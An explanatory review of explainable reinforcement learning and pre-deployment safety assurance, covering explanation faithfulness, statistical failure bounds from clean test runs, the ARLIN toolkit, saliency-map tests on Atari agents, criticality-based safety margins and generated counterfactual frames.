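# Explainable reinforcement learning and numerical safety assurance before deployment

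## What an explanation and a numerical safety claim say about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Researchers train agents to play games, steer robots, drive cars and manage power grids. The rule a trained agent follows is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An engineer can examine every parameter and still not know what the agent will do in a situation it has never encountered.

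Explainable reinforcement learning produces accounts of why an agent acts as it does. Safety verification checks whether an agent can break a stated requirement or, in its probabilistic form, how often it will. The two fields have had less contact than one might expect. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and lists model checking, a standard verification technique, among the neighbouring fields that explanation researchers ought to explore. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine the two aims. They use a generative model to help bound an agent's chance of failure and call this a step toward explainable systems that can provide "quantifiable assurances of safety before deployment". How close any method comes to that goal depends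 on what it explains and what its probability measures.

### The agent and its task

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses a navigation task like that of a small delivery robot that has to cross a room full of pillars to reach a door. The robot receives distance readings from a lidar (a laser rangefinder) and information about the goal, and picks one of three actions: forward, left or right.

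Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Its states are the possible situations, here the robot's positions and headings among the pillars, and its actions are the three moves. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Suppose the floor beside each pillar is slippery. When the robot turns left there, it nearly always ends up facing left, but one time in a hundred its wheels slip and it slides forward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, say +1 for reaching the door, −1 for hitting a pillar and −0.01 for every step.

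The agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over the actions. When the agent cannot see the whole state, as when one pillar hides another, the policy works from a partial observation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

An agent can earn a high return and still be unsafe. Suppose a shortcut between two pillars saves 20 steps but carries a 5% risk of collision. Taking the detour reduces the return by 0.2 in step penalties, while the risk of collision reduces the expected return by only 0.1, since one time in twenty a −1 replaces a +1. The best policy under this reward therefore takes the shortcut and hits a pillar in one run out of twenty.

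One run of the agent produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. For a policy π that picks a single action in each state, the probability of a particular trajectory τ is

P(τ) = P(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × p(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) × …

where s₀ is the starting state and p is the transition function. The policy appears in every factor after the first. Change the way the robot steers, and the states in which it must steer next change too.

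An image classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next, so its error rate on a good test set is a fair guide to later performance. When the robot drifts a few centimetres towards a pillar, however, its next reading comes from a spot it seldom visited in training. Its choice there is less reliable, and the next drift may be larger. Even without this feedback, a 0.1% chance of a bad move at each step gives an 18% chance of at least one bad move in 200 steps. The feedback can raise that chance, or lower it if the agent has learned to recover.

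Marzari and colleagues accordingly distinguish checks on a single decision from checks on a whole run. A single-decision check can test, for example, whether a robot with a pillar directly ahead would ever choose "forward" if every lidar reading could be off by some limited amount. Existing tools can do this from the network alone. But a policy can pass at every step and still crash, because small errors accumulate. To rule out a crash over a whole run, the analyst also needs to know how the room responds to the robot's moves, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the run.

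### What an explanation can explain

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot turned left at a pillar, while a global explanation covers how the robot's whole policy behaves in general.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives a clear example of a local explanation. For a chosen state, it computes the connected neighbourhood of states in which the agent takes the same action, and the smallest changes to the state that would alter that action. In the robot's case, the result might be that it turns left as long as the pillar is within three grid cells, and that moving the pillar one cell further away would make the robot go forward. Such an altered situation is called a counterfactual. The algorithm searches the policy's own responses rather than those of a simplified copy, so the answer is exact, but the method applies only to tasks with discrete states.

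A global explanation might be a decision tree that reproduces the robot's choices, a graph of the situations it moves through, or a selection of revealing runs. Saulières sorts the literature by what each work explains and finds 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on particular sequences of actions. He attributes the gap to the influence of research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain. The gap is a drawback for safety because accidents unfold over a sequence of actions.

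Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Some policies are readable by construction because the agent learns a set of rules, a small tree or an equation whose decisions anyone can follow. Post-hoc explanations are produced after training and leave the policy unchanged. One common post-hoc method trains a readable surrogate to imitate the network and measures the surrogate's fidelity, the share of decisions on which the two agree. At 98% fidelity, they disagree about four times in a run of 200 steps, and the average doesn't show whether those disagreements occur on open floor or beside a pillar.

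### Faithfulness

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to trained agents. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation, and takes it for the model's real basis for the prediction.

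User studies do not establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the tool would make better decisions, because the highlights look more sensible when the model is correct, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Saulières finds that only 55 of 238 works in explainable reinforcement learning included a user study, and calls for more. More studies would help show which explanations people can use, but faithfulness has to be tested separately. This also applies to readable policies, since Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified.

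Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path for the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model before and after a round of reinforcement learning, using 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the written reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse. With 200 samples the result is only suggestive, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and performance inconclusive. Still, it is a reason not to treat good driving as evidence that the written reasoning is sound.

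The most demanding test of an explanation is to change it and see whether the model's action changes to match. If the model has written "keep lane" and an experimenter replaces this with "turn right", a faithful model's path must turn right. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way but find it impractical to train for directly, so they check instead that the observation, the stated reasons and the action are consistent with one another. A faithful model will pass this check, but they acknowledge that a model may also pass if it computes its action some other way and generates a consistent explanation alongside it.

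*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing explanations by prediction instead. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do on a slightly different input. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. This standard is attractive for people who have to rely on an agent, because they mostly want to know what it will do next.

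An explanation can pass the prediction test even if its account of the mechanism is wrong. Suppose two robots both avoid every pillar in a room. One relies on its lidar. The other works out its position from the distance and direction of the door, and has in effect memorised where the pillars stand. "It turns when a pillar is near" correctly predicts what both robots do until somebody moves a pillar. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way, and the two robots are a counterexample. How well the prediction test works therefore depends on which variations the experimenter thinks to try.

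Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so on some inputs the two will differ. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

### The parts of a numerical safety claim

A usable safety claim states the conditions, the failure and the evidence, as in "If the robot starts from a random free spot in this room, the probability that it hits a pillar within 200 steps is at most 0.003, with 95% confidence, based on 1,000 independent simulated runs without a collision." No one can check the claim "The robot is 99.7% safe" because it leaves out these details.

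The safety property is "no pillar hit within 200 steps". It does not count hitting a person or standing still forever as a failure. Some properties, such as a limit on average speed, cannot be checked from a single state, so Prashant and Easwaran label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. The 200-step time horizon matters just as much, because risk accumulates over repeated trips. If the robot makes 100 such trips in a day, each with an independent 0.003 chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision that day is about 26%.

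A numerical safety claim also depends on the starting conditions. Suppose the robot always crashes when it starts from one tight corner that makes up 0.2% of the floor, and never otherwise. A claim that it rarely crashes is true on average across the floor, but if the owner puts the charging dock in that corner, the robot will crash every time it starts from the dock.

The 0.003 is ε, the claimed upper limit on the chance of failure. The 95% is the confidence, 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of a misleading sample, here 0.05. Papers do not use "confidence" consistently. Prashant and Easwaran call δ itself the confidence and set it to 0.001, which is 99.9% confidence in the usual sense.

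Finally, the number may be based on a mathematical model or a set of runs. Suppose a route takes the robot past three pillars, and it turns away from each one unless its wheels slip, in which case it hits the pillar. If the probability of a slip is 0.01 at each pillar, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.030. This result is exact within the model and involves no sampling, so it has no δ. Model checking computes such probabilities for models with far more states. But if the wheels slip twice as often on the real floor, the real probability is about 0.059, and a more careful calculation with the same model would not reveal the difference.

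A tester can estimate a bound by running the robot and counting failures, without knowing the slip probability. This method can give a wrong bound with probability up to δ, and the bound holds only for conditions like those of the runs. The runs usually take place in a simulator, in which case the bound also depends on whether the slip probability chosen for the simulator is accurate.

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three goals of safety validation: to find any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail (falsification), to find the most likely such sequence, and to estimate the probability of failure. A falsification tool can find a crash in minutes without showing how often crashes happen. To estimate the probability of failure, the analyst needs a model of which disturbances are likely, based on expert knowledge or real-world data.

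### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that the robot completes N runs and hits nothing. Let q be its true probability of failure in one run, which nobody knows. If the runs are independent, all N come out clean with probability (1 − q)^N. If the robot is worse than claimed, so that q is greater than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^N. A tester who wants at most a probability δ of passing such a robot therefore needs

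(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

The smallest ε that N clean runs support is 1 − δ^(1/N), which is close to ln(1/δ)/N when ε is small. With 1,000 clean runs, ε is about 0.003 at 95% confidence and about 0.007 at 99.9%. Because ln(1/0.05) is about 3, testers working at 95% confidence can estimate ε by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. Prashant and Easwaran use a more general inequality that allows for observed failures and parameters fitted to the data. With no failures and a single parameter, it reduces to this bound.

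| Claimed limit on failure (ε) | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence in a safety claim takes far fewer extra runs than lowering ε, the limit on the probability of failure. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of runs by a little over two, while making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand. At one minute per run, three million runs in a real room would take nearly six years without a break. A single collision in 1,000 runs also weakens the claim, raising the 95% limit from 0.003 to about 0.0047.

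The 95% means that the test would pass a robot worse than the limit at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular robot is within the limit, which also depends on how good such robots tend to be. A test with no collisions is also weak evidence about rare failures, since a robot that crashes once in 10,000 runs will complete 1,000 runs without a collision about nine times in ten.

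The derivation also assumes that the policy stays fixed and that the tester reports every test. If a team tests ten versions of the robot, each slightly worse than the 0.003 limit, and ships the first to record 1,000 clean runs, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single version. The runs must also resemble the robot's later use. Prashant and Easwaran assume that trajectories sampled in training represent those in deployment, and call the assumption trivial. This is hard to accept because their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

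### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of some data and can produce new examples of it. Many have an encoder, which compresses an input such as a camera image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. Similar images tend to lie close together in the space of these lists, called the latent space, so a small move in it decodes into a slightly different scene. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a bell-shaped distribution over latent points instead of a single point, which makes it possible to decode a randomly drawn point into a plausible new example. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and makes a new example by starting from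 pure noise and removing it step by step.

A generative model can help explain an agent's behavior by supplying the altered scenes needed for counterfactuals. Foutter and colleagues used an image-editing model to build unusual driving scenes, and measured how much a policy's stated reasons and actions responded to them. A generative model can also support a numerical safety claim by supplying situations too rare or dangerous to stage. But a failure rate measured on generated scenes applies only to the distribution of scenes the model produces. A model trained only on daytime photographs will produce few or no night scenes, so even a million more runs on its output would reveal little about how the agent performs at night.

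### Why one might want both

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing autonomous systems, puts failure-probability estimation, formal methods and explainability in one framework. The two pillar-avoiding robots show why they belong together. Both can complete 1,000 clean runs in the fixed room, and the limit of 0.003 then applies to each, even though one reads its lidar and the other has memorised the room. Only a faithful explanation can tell them apart, and an owner who plans to rearrange the pillars needs to know which robot they have. An explanation can therefore show which changes would make the limit no longer hold.

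An explanation cannot replace the numerical safety claim. "It turns left when a pillar is within a metre" may be a perfectly faithful account of the policy, but it contains no information about how often the wheels slip. The evidence that an explanation is faithful also depends on which moments were sampled. If a researcher checked it on a thousand ordinary moments in open floor, the check provides little evidence that it is faithful in the few moments beside a pillar when the robot crashes.

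## Inspecting a trained agent: the main kinds of explanation and the ARLIN toolkit

Developers can inspect the pillar-avoiding robot in several ways before letting it into a real room. Each method covers only some safety questions, and a developer who has answered one question can easily assume that the rest are settled.

### What the methods compute

Most methods for explaining a single action rank the parts of the input by their influence on the choice. If the input is an image, the ranking is usually a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image. A researcher can make one by blurring a small patch, rerunning the network and recording how much its output changes, then repeating for every patch. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, or attention weights, which set how much each region contributes inside the network.

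When the agent's input is a list of measurements, researchers often use SHAP, which estimates each measurement's contribution by comparing the network's output with and without it, averaged over many combinations of the other measurements. For the robot, the result might be "the three leftmost lidar readings account for most of the right turn". Such a ranking can reveal that the robot depends on something irrelevant, such as a mark on the wall, but not whether it would crash if someone painted over the mark. A few methods go further and generate an altered picture in which the agent would have acted differently.

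Some methods use Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the return it will collect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. HIGHLIGHTS summarises a policy by using Q-values to find the moments when the choice of action matters most. It shows each one in a short clip with the steps before and after it. A summary of the robot might be five clips of it squeezing between two pillars. Developers can see how it handles these situations, but they don't learn how often they occur. HIGHLIGHTS also misses any danger that the Q-values don't reflect. For example, if the robot has never met a glass door and its Q-values in front of one are all about equal, HIGHLIGHTS will not select that moment.

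Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and learns separate Q-values for each, so that a developer can compare two actions part by part. For the robot whose shortcut saves 20 steps but carries a 5% risk of collision, the shortcut scores 0.2 better than the detour on time, 0.05 worse on collisions and 0.05 worse on arrivals. The developer can see from this that the agent is trading safety for speed. If the penalty for a collision is exactly 1 and later rewards are not discounted, the collision part also gives the agent's estimate of the collision probability, here 5%. The method does not check this estimate against the real collision rate.

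In his survey, Saulières lists four works that explain an action by the probability of reaching a certain kind of state, such as the goal. One of them computes each state's chance of success while the agent is still learning and its policy is changing, so the result may partly describe earlier versions of the agent.

A causal account links actions, features of the state and outcomes in a graph whose arrows stand for causes. For a simulated lunar lander, the graph might show that firing the main engine reduces the falling speed, which makes a safe landing more likely. An investigator can use such a graph to trace a crash back to the action that caused it. Some researchers draw the graph by hand and others learn it from recorded runs. Either way, the graph will not account for a cause that nobody drew or recorded, such as a gust of wind.

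Saulières counts 34 works that build readable surrogates of the whole policy, half of them decision trees. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) instead divides the states into regions, each made up of the states nearest to one central point, and fits a separate linear formula in each region. Near a doorway, the formula might be "steering angle = 0.6 × bearing of the door". An engineer can check the formulas for dangerous ones, and can sometimes prove that a decision tree has no dangerous branch. These findings do not apply to the original network in states where it and the surrogate output different actions.

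Few of the surveyed works compare their explanations with those of another method, so developers have little evidence for choosing between methods.

### ARLIN

ARLIN, short for Assured Reinforcement Learning Model Interrogation, combines several of these ideas to look for an agent's weak points before deployment. It is an open-source Python library from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023) explain how it works and try it on one agent.

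The user runs the trained agent in its environment. At every step, ARLIN records the observation, the action, the reward and internal data such as the values computed by the network's inner layers and the expected return from that step on. A method called t-SNE turns each step's internal data into a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar steps close together. Clustering algorithms then sort the steps into groups. For each group, ARLIN reports the average reward, the average expected return and the average confidence, which is the probability that the policy assigns to its most probable action.

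ARLIN also draws a graph, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, in which each group is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the agent moved between those groups in the recorded runs, and its label gives the action that caused the move. A user can pick a group in which runs end badly and follow the arrows back to find where the agent could still have avoided that ending.

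Tapley and colleagues used a publicly available agent for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. They interpreted the averages first and then looked at images from three groups to see whether they were right:

- In group 23, where runs ended, both the expected return and the reward were low. They took this for a failure that the agent's estimates had predicted, and the images showed the craft hitting the ground hard.
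- In group 24, where runs also ended, the expected return was high and the reward low, which pointed to an unpredicted failure. The images showed the craft drifting off the edge of the screen.
- Group 9 combined a low reward with high confidence and an expected return near zero. It turned out to be a late correction, in which the craft moved left to get between the flags.

They also judged that one group of starting positions was harder than another, because the agent's confidence and expected return were low there.

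Group 24 is the most useful finding because a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the agent's expected return dropped could have missed this failure. A developer who knows about it can add training runs near the edge of the screen. But there is little evidence that ARLIN improves safety. The demonstration covers one agent in a simple game, and Tapley and colleagues do not report retraining it to see whether it then failed less often. Low confidence is also hard to interpret. They note that it can mean that the agent had too little training, that the situation is difficult, or that the choice of action makes no difference at that point.

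ARLIN gives no probability of failure. A user could calculate a bound by counting how many recorded runs ended in groups 23 and 24, but this would require only the outcomes of the runs, not the map or the graph. Estimating the risk from the graph would be worse. For example, a group near the ground might contain equal numbers of upright craft, which never crash, and tilted craft, which crash one time in five. The graph would then show a 10% chance of a crash from that group, which is wrong for every craft in it. The graph also omits any failure that never happened in the recorded runs.

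### A test of saliency maps

Tapley and colleagues checked their interpretations by looking at images, but many users of saliency maps do not check theirs. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behavior that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. For 40 of the claims, the researchers went beyond describing where the map was bright and proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. They reported further experiments for only three of the 46 claims.

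Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained to play Atari games. Blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture the game could never display, so the network's response to it may mean little. They therefore used a version of the games that let them set the position of every object, so they could change the game itself instead of the pixels. If an agent has learned a concept, its saliency map should respond to that concept wherever it appears.

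In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim that trained agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. When the researchers shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways, the map became dimmer around the tunnel after a move to the left and brighter after a move to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. Because the brightness depended heavily on location, it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

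In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score almost all the time, even though a player doesn't need to watch it. Atrey and colleagues made the game display false scores in four ways: a fixed number, a steady countdown, random numbers and repeated resets to zero. All four changed how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The correlations between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

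The enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up when they came close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak, and for two of the five enemies it was opposite to the expected direction. One enemy showed a statistically significant correlation of −0.28 in the expected direction, but when Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy nearer or farther, the correlation shrank to −0.03.

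They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. The step from bright pixels to a concept such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy" failed, but the tests do not show that the maps are wrong about which pixels affect the network's output. In Amidar, the map drew attention to a real weakness, because an agent that dies when somebody alters the score display is not safe to rely on. But only the experiment showed how much harm depending on the display could do. The findings come from two games and one training algorithm, so they do not settle how often such explanations fail elsewhere.

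Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that compares explanations of this type on fidelity, stability and computing time. Foutter and colleagues define an explanation as faithful only if changing the stated reason changes the car's path, following the same logic as the Atari tests.

### Criticality and safety margins

A developer who knows which inputs influenced a decision may still want to know how much harm a mistake would do at that moment. Grushin, Woods and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in a short paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and developed it fully in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In Pong, a video version of table tennis, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away but can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

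They define the true criticality of a moment t as the expected loss of reward if the agent takes n random actions in a row and then returns to its policy π:

c(t, n) = E[R | π] − E[R | n random actions from t, then π]

Here R is the return from t onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions n for which the loss c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ up to n, where ζ is a tolerance the user chooses.

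To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues save the game at moment t, let the agent play on, and add up its reward. They then reload the game many times, make the first n actions random, and subtract the average reward of these runs from the normal run's reward. In their experiments, each step's reward counted 1% less than the one before, so they stopped counting after 459 steps because later steps carried less than 1% of the total weight. They repeated the random runs until the margin of error was at most 0.2 units of reward.

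Measuring true criticality takes too long while an agent is acting, so during play Grushin and colleagues use a quick substitute, which they call proxy criticality. It is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values or, for an agent that outputs probabilities, between the logarithms of its highest and lowest action probabilities. The proxy has no clear meaning on its own and is sometimes wrong. To calibrate it, they ran 1,000 games for each agent, picked one moment from each game, and recorded the proxy at that moment along with the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare.

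They then estimate the distribution of true criticality for a given proxy value from moments with similar values, and take its 95th percentile as an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the bound at the current proxy value is 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.8 for four and 1.7 for eight. A user who tolerates a loss of 0.5 gets a safety margin of 2, and a user who tolerates 1.0 gets a margin of 4. If these bounds are tabulated in advance, the user can look up the margin during play.

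Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a shooting game. For each game they trained one agent with the APE-X algorithm and another with A3C. They calculated bounds from 760 moments and checked them against 200 others. The bounds should have held 95% of the time, and they held 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, the agent and n. With 200 test moments, sampling error alone could account for a shortfall of two percentage points.

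This success rate is an average over all proxy values. At any single value, the bound rests on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 moments, and the researchers roughly calculate that it might hold 8 to 10 percentage points less often than intended. The calibration is weakest where mistakes are likely to matter most. Grushin and colleagues discarded the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values, because the data there were sparse, and did not sample the last 32 steps of any game.

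They also measured whether safety margins shrink before the agent loses in Beamrider. The table gives the average margins over 100 games.

| Agent and tolerated loss | Whole game | 4 steps before a loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

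All the margins are well below average one step before a loss. The A3C agent's margins are already low four steps before, but the APE-X agent's are still close to average then, so its warning comes very late.

The proxy was in the top 5% of its values just before 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of the APE-X agent's. Flagging 5% of moments at random would catch about 5% of losses. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised one decision in twenty could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This is optimistic because the 47% was measured at the last step before each loss, when it may be too late to help, and no human supervisor took part in the experiment.

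*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for human operators that combines safety margins with explanations. A low margin marks a decision that deserves attention, and altered game images show what would have to change for the agent to choose another action. In one Beamrider scene, the agent moves right to avoid an obstacle on its left, but moves left when the obstacle is shifted to the right. Woods and colleagues present a few such scenes and call much of the work exploratory, so the prototype has yet to be shown to improve operators' decisions.

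### Expected loss and the probability of harm

A small expected loss does not mean a small chance of harm. Suppose a random move at one spot in the robot's room always leads to a ten-step detour and never to a collision. At 0.01 per step, the expected loss is 0.1. At another spot, a random move causes a collision 5% of the time and otherwise loses no reward. A collision replaces a reward of +1 with −1, so the expected loss is also 0.1. The two spots have the same true criticality, but the chance of harm is zero at the first and 5% at the second.

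True criticality also measures only what random actions would add to the agent's own losses. If the robot is driving straight at a pillar because its policy misjudges the distance, random moves can hardly make things worse, and some would save it. Its true criticality just before the crash is therefore zero or negative. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that margins still fell before losses in Beamrider because the proxy stays high in scenes that resemble others where the agent's choice mattered. The warning therefore depends on the proxy being a poor estimate of true criticality at that moment, and a more accurate proxy could remove the warning.

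The 95% in a safety margin is the share of moments with a similar proxy value in which the expected loss stays within the tolerance, not the confidence 1 − δ. In a run of 200 steps, the expected loss may exceed the tolerance at about ten steps, and the bound doesn't limit by how much. The expected loss is also an average over many random sequences of actions, so a few of those sequences may end in a crash even when the average is within the tolerance.

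A different reward would bring the two quantities closer together. If the robot received −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, with no discount for later rewards, its true criticality would equal how much n random actions increase the probability of a collision. The first term in the formula, the expected reward under the agent's own policy, would then be minus the probability of a collision without random actions. That probability is the one required for a safety claim. Grushin and colleagues could measure this term with a single run because their games are deterministic. On a slippery floor the outcome varies from run to run, so bounding the probability would require many runs from the same starting point.

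## Generated images that show what would change an agent's decision

The shifted obstacle in the Beamrider prototype is an example of a counterfactual state, a scene as close as possible to the present one in which the agent would choose a different action. When a state is a short list of discrete values, a program can find the nearest such scene by exact search, as STACHE does, but an image has far too many possible variations for that. A program that alters pixels freely may flip the network's decision with a change too small to see, or may fill the picture with noise. A generative model is less likely to do either because it has learned what the agent's images normally look like.

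### Removing the action from the encoding

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built a model that generates such images for agents that play Atari games. They divide the trained agent's network into two parts, A and π. A turns a frame s into 256 numbers, z = A(s), and π turns z into a probability for each action. They then train an encoder E, which compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator G, which redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so that they can change the probabilities and see what G draws.

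If G is trained only to reproduce the original frames, it learns to ignore the action probabilities, because the encoding already contains everything it needs. Olson and colleagues therefore add a discriminator D, a network trained to predict the action probabilities from E(s) alone. As D improves, they train E to make D's prediction as uncertain as possible, which forces E to drop the details that reveal the agent's choice. For a robot with a camera, the encoding might keep the colour of the walls but lose the pillar straight ahead. G would then need the action probabilities to determine whether to draw a pillar. A weight, λ, controls how strongly the training pushes E to discard these details. The pictures hardly change if λ is too low and become distorted if it is too high.

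Simply setting the probability of the desired action to 1 can produce poor pictures, since the agent may never output such probabilities. Olson and colleagues instead train another encoder and decoder, E_w and D_w, on the agent's internal numbers z. These form a Wasserstein autoencoder, which arranges the data in a compact latent space where points near real examples decode into plausible values. To show when the agent would have taken action a′, the system then follows four steps:

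1. It encodes the agent's internal numbers for the present frame as a point in this latent space.
2. It moves the point, z_w, in small steps to minimise ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)). The first term keeps the point close to where it started, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable.
3. It decodes the new point into a new set of action probabilities.
4. It gives these probabilities to G, together with the original encoding E(s), and G draws the counterfactual frame.

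A coloured overlay marks the differences from the original. In Q*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its squares, one generated frame changed the colour of a single square. This suggested that the agent would have hopped the other way if it had already visited that square. Small objects such as bullets sometimes vanish from the generated frames because they cover so few pixels that training hardly penalises G for leaving them out.

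### Two user studies

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the generated frames looked real. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames scored 4.97 on average, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the model 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but this does not show that people couldn't tell them apart, and the gap of almost one point suggests that some could.

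The second study tested whether the frames could help non-experts find a flawed agent. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal average scores, but one could not see the part of the screen that shows its own ship. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning and which of four kinds of object it could not see. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent, noted what the agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their notes, and answered the two questions again.

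Half of the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames chosen from 25 million recorded steps. Each real frame was the closest match to the original, as measured by the agent's internal numbers, among frames where the agent had taken a different action.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent from the video | Found it after the explanations | Also named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
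| Generated frames (30 people) | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| Nearest real frames (30 people) | 19 | 14 | 5 |

Nobody in either group had named the flaw from the video alone. In the generated frames, the flawed agent's ship never moved, which was a strong clue that its position made no difference to the agent. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, and participants could not tell which difference mattered. According to one passage in the paper, the real frames also helped people find the flawed agent, but the number who found it declined, though not by a statistically significant amount.

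The result for generated frames is impressive, but participants had an easier task than a developer would. They knew that exactly one of the two agents was flawed, whereas a developer usually has one agent and does not know whether it is flawed. Olson and colleagues also set λ to 100 for the flawed agent, twice their usual value, to make the changes in its frames easier to see.

### Translating frames between actions

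This training doesn't directly require the agent to choose a′ when it sees the finished picture. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by treating the task as image translation, like software that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leaves the background alone. It groups recorded frames by the action the agent takes in each, so that translating a "left" frame into the "right" group should change only what matters to that choice.

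The method uses StarGAN, a generative adversarial network that can translate images between many groups. Its generator receives a frame and a target action. Its discriminator predicts whether a frame is real and which action the agent would take in it. The generator learns to make frames that look real and that the discriminator assigns to the target action. It also learns to translate these frames back to the original action and recover something close to the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, so it works without access to the agent's network.

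Huber and colleagues then ran each agent on the generated frames and measured what they call validity, the share of frames in which the agent takes the target action. They compared their method with that of Olson and colleagues on three Pacman agents, trained with different rewards, and on the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Unchanged pixel values, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values, Olson and colleagues |
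|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pacman, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pacman, fear of ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

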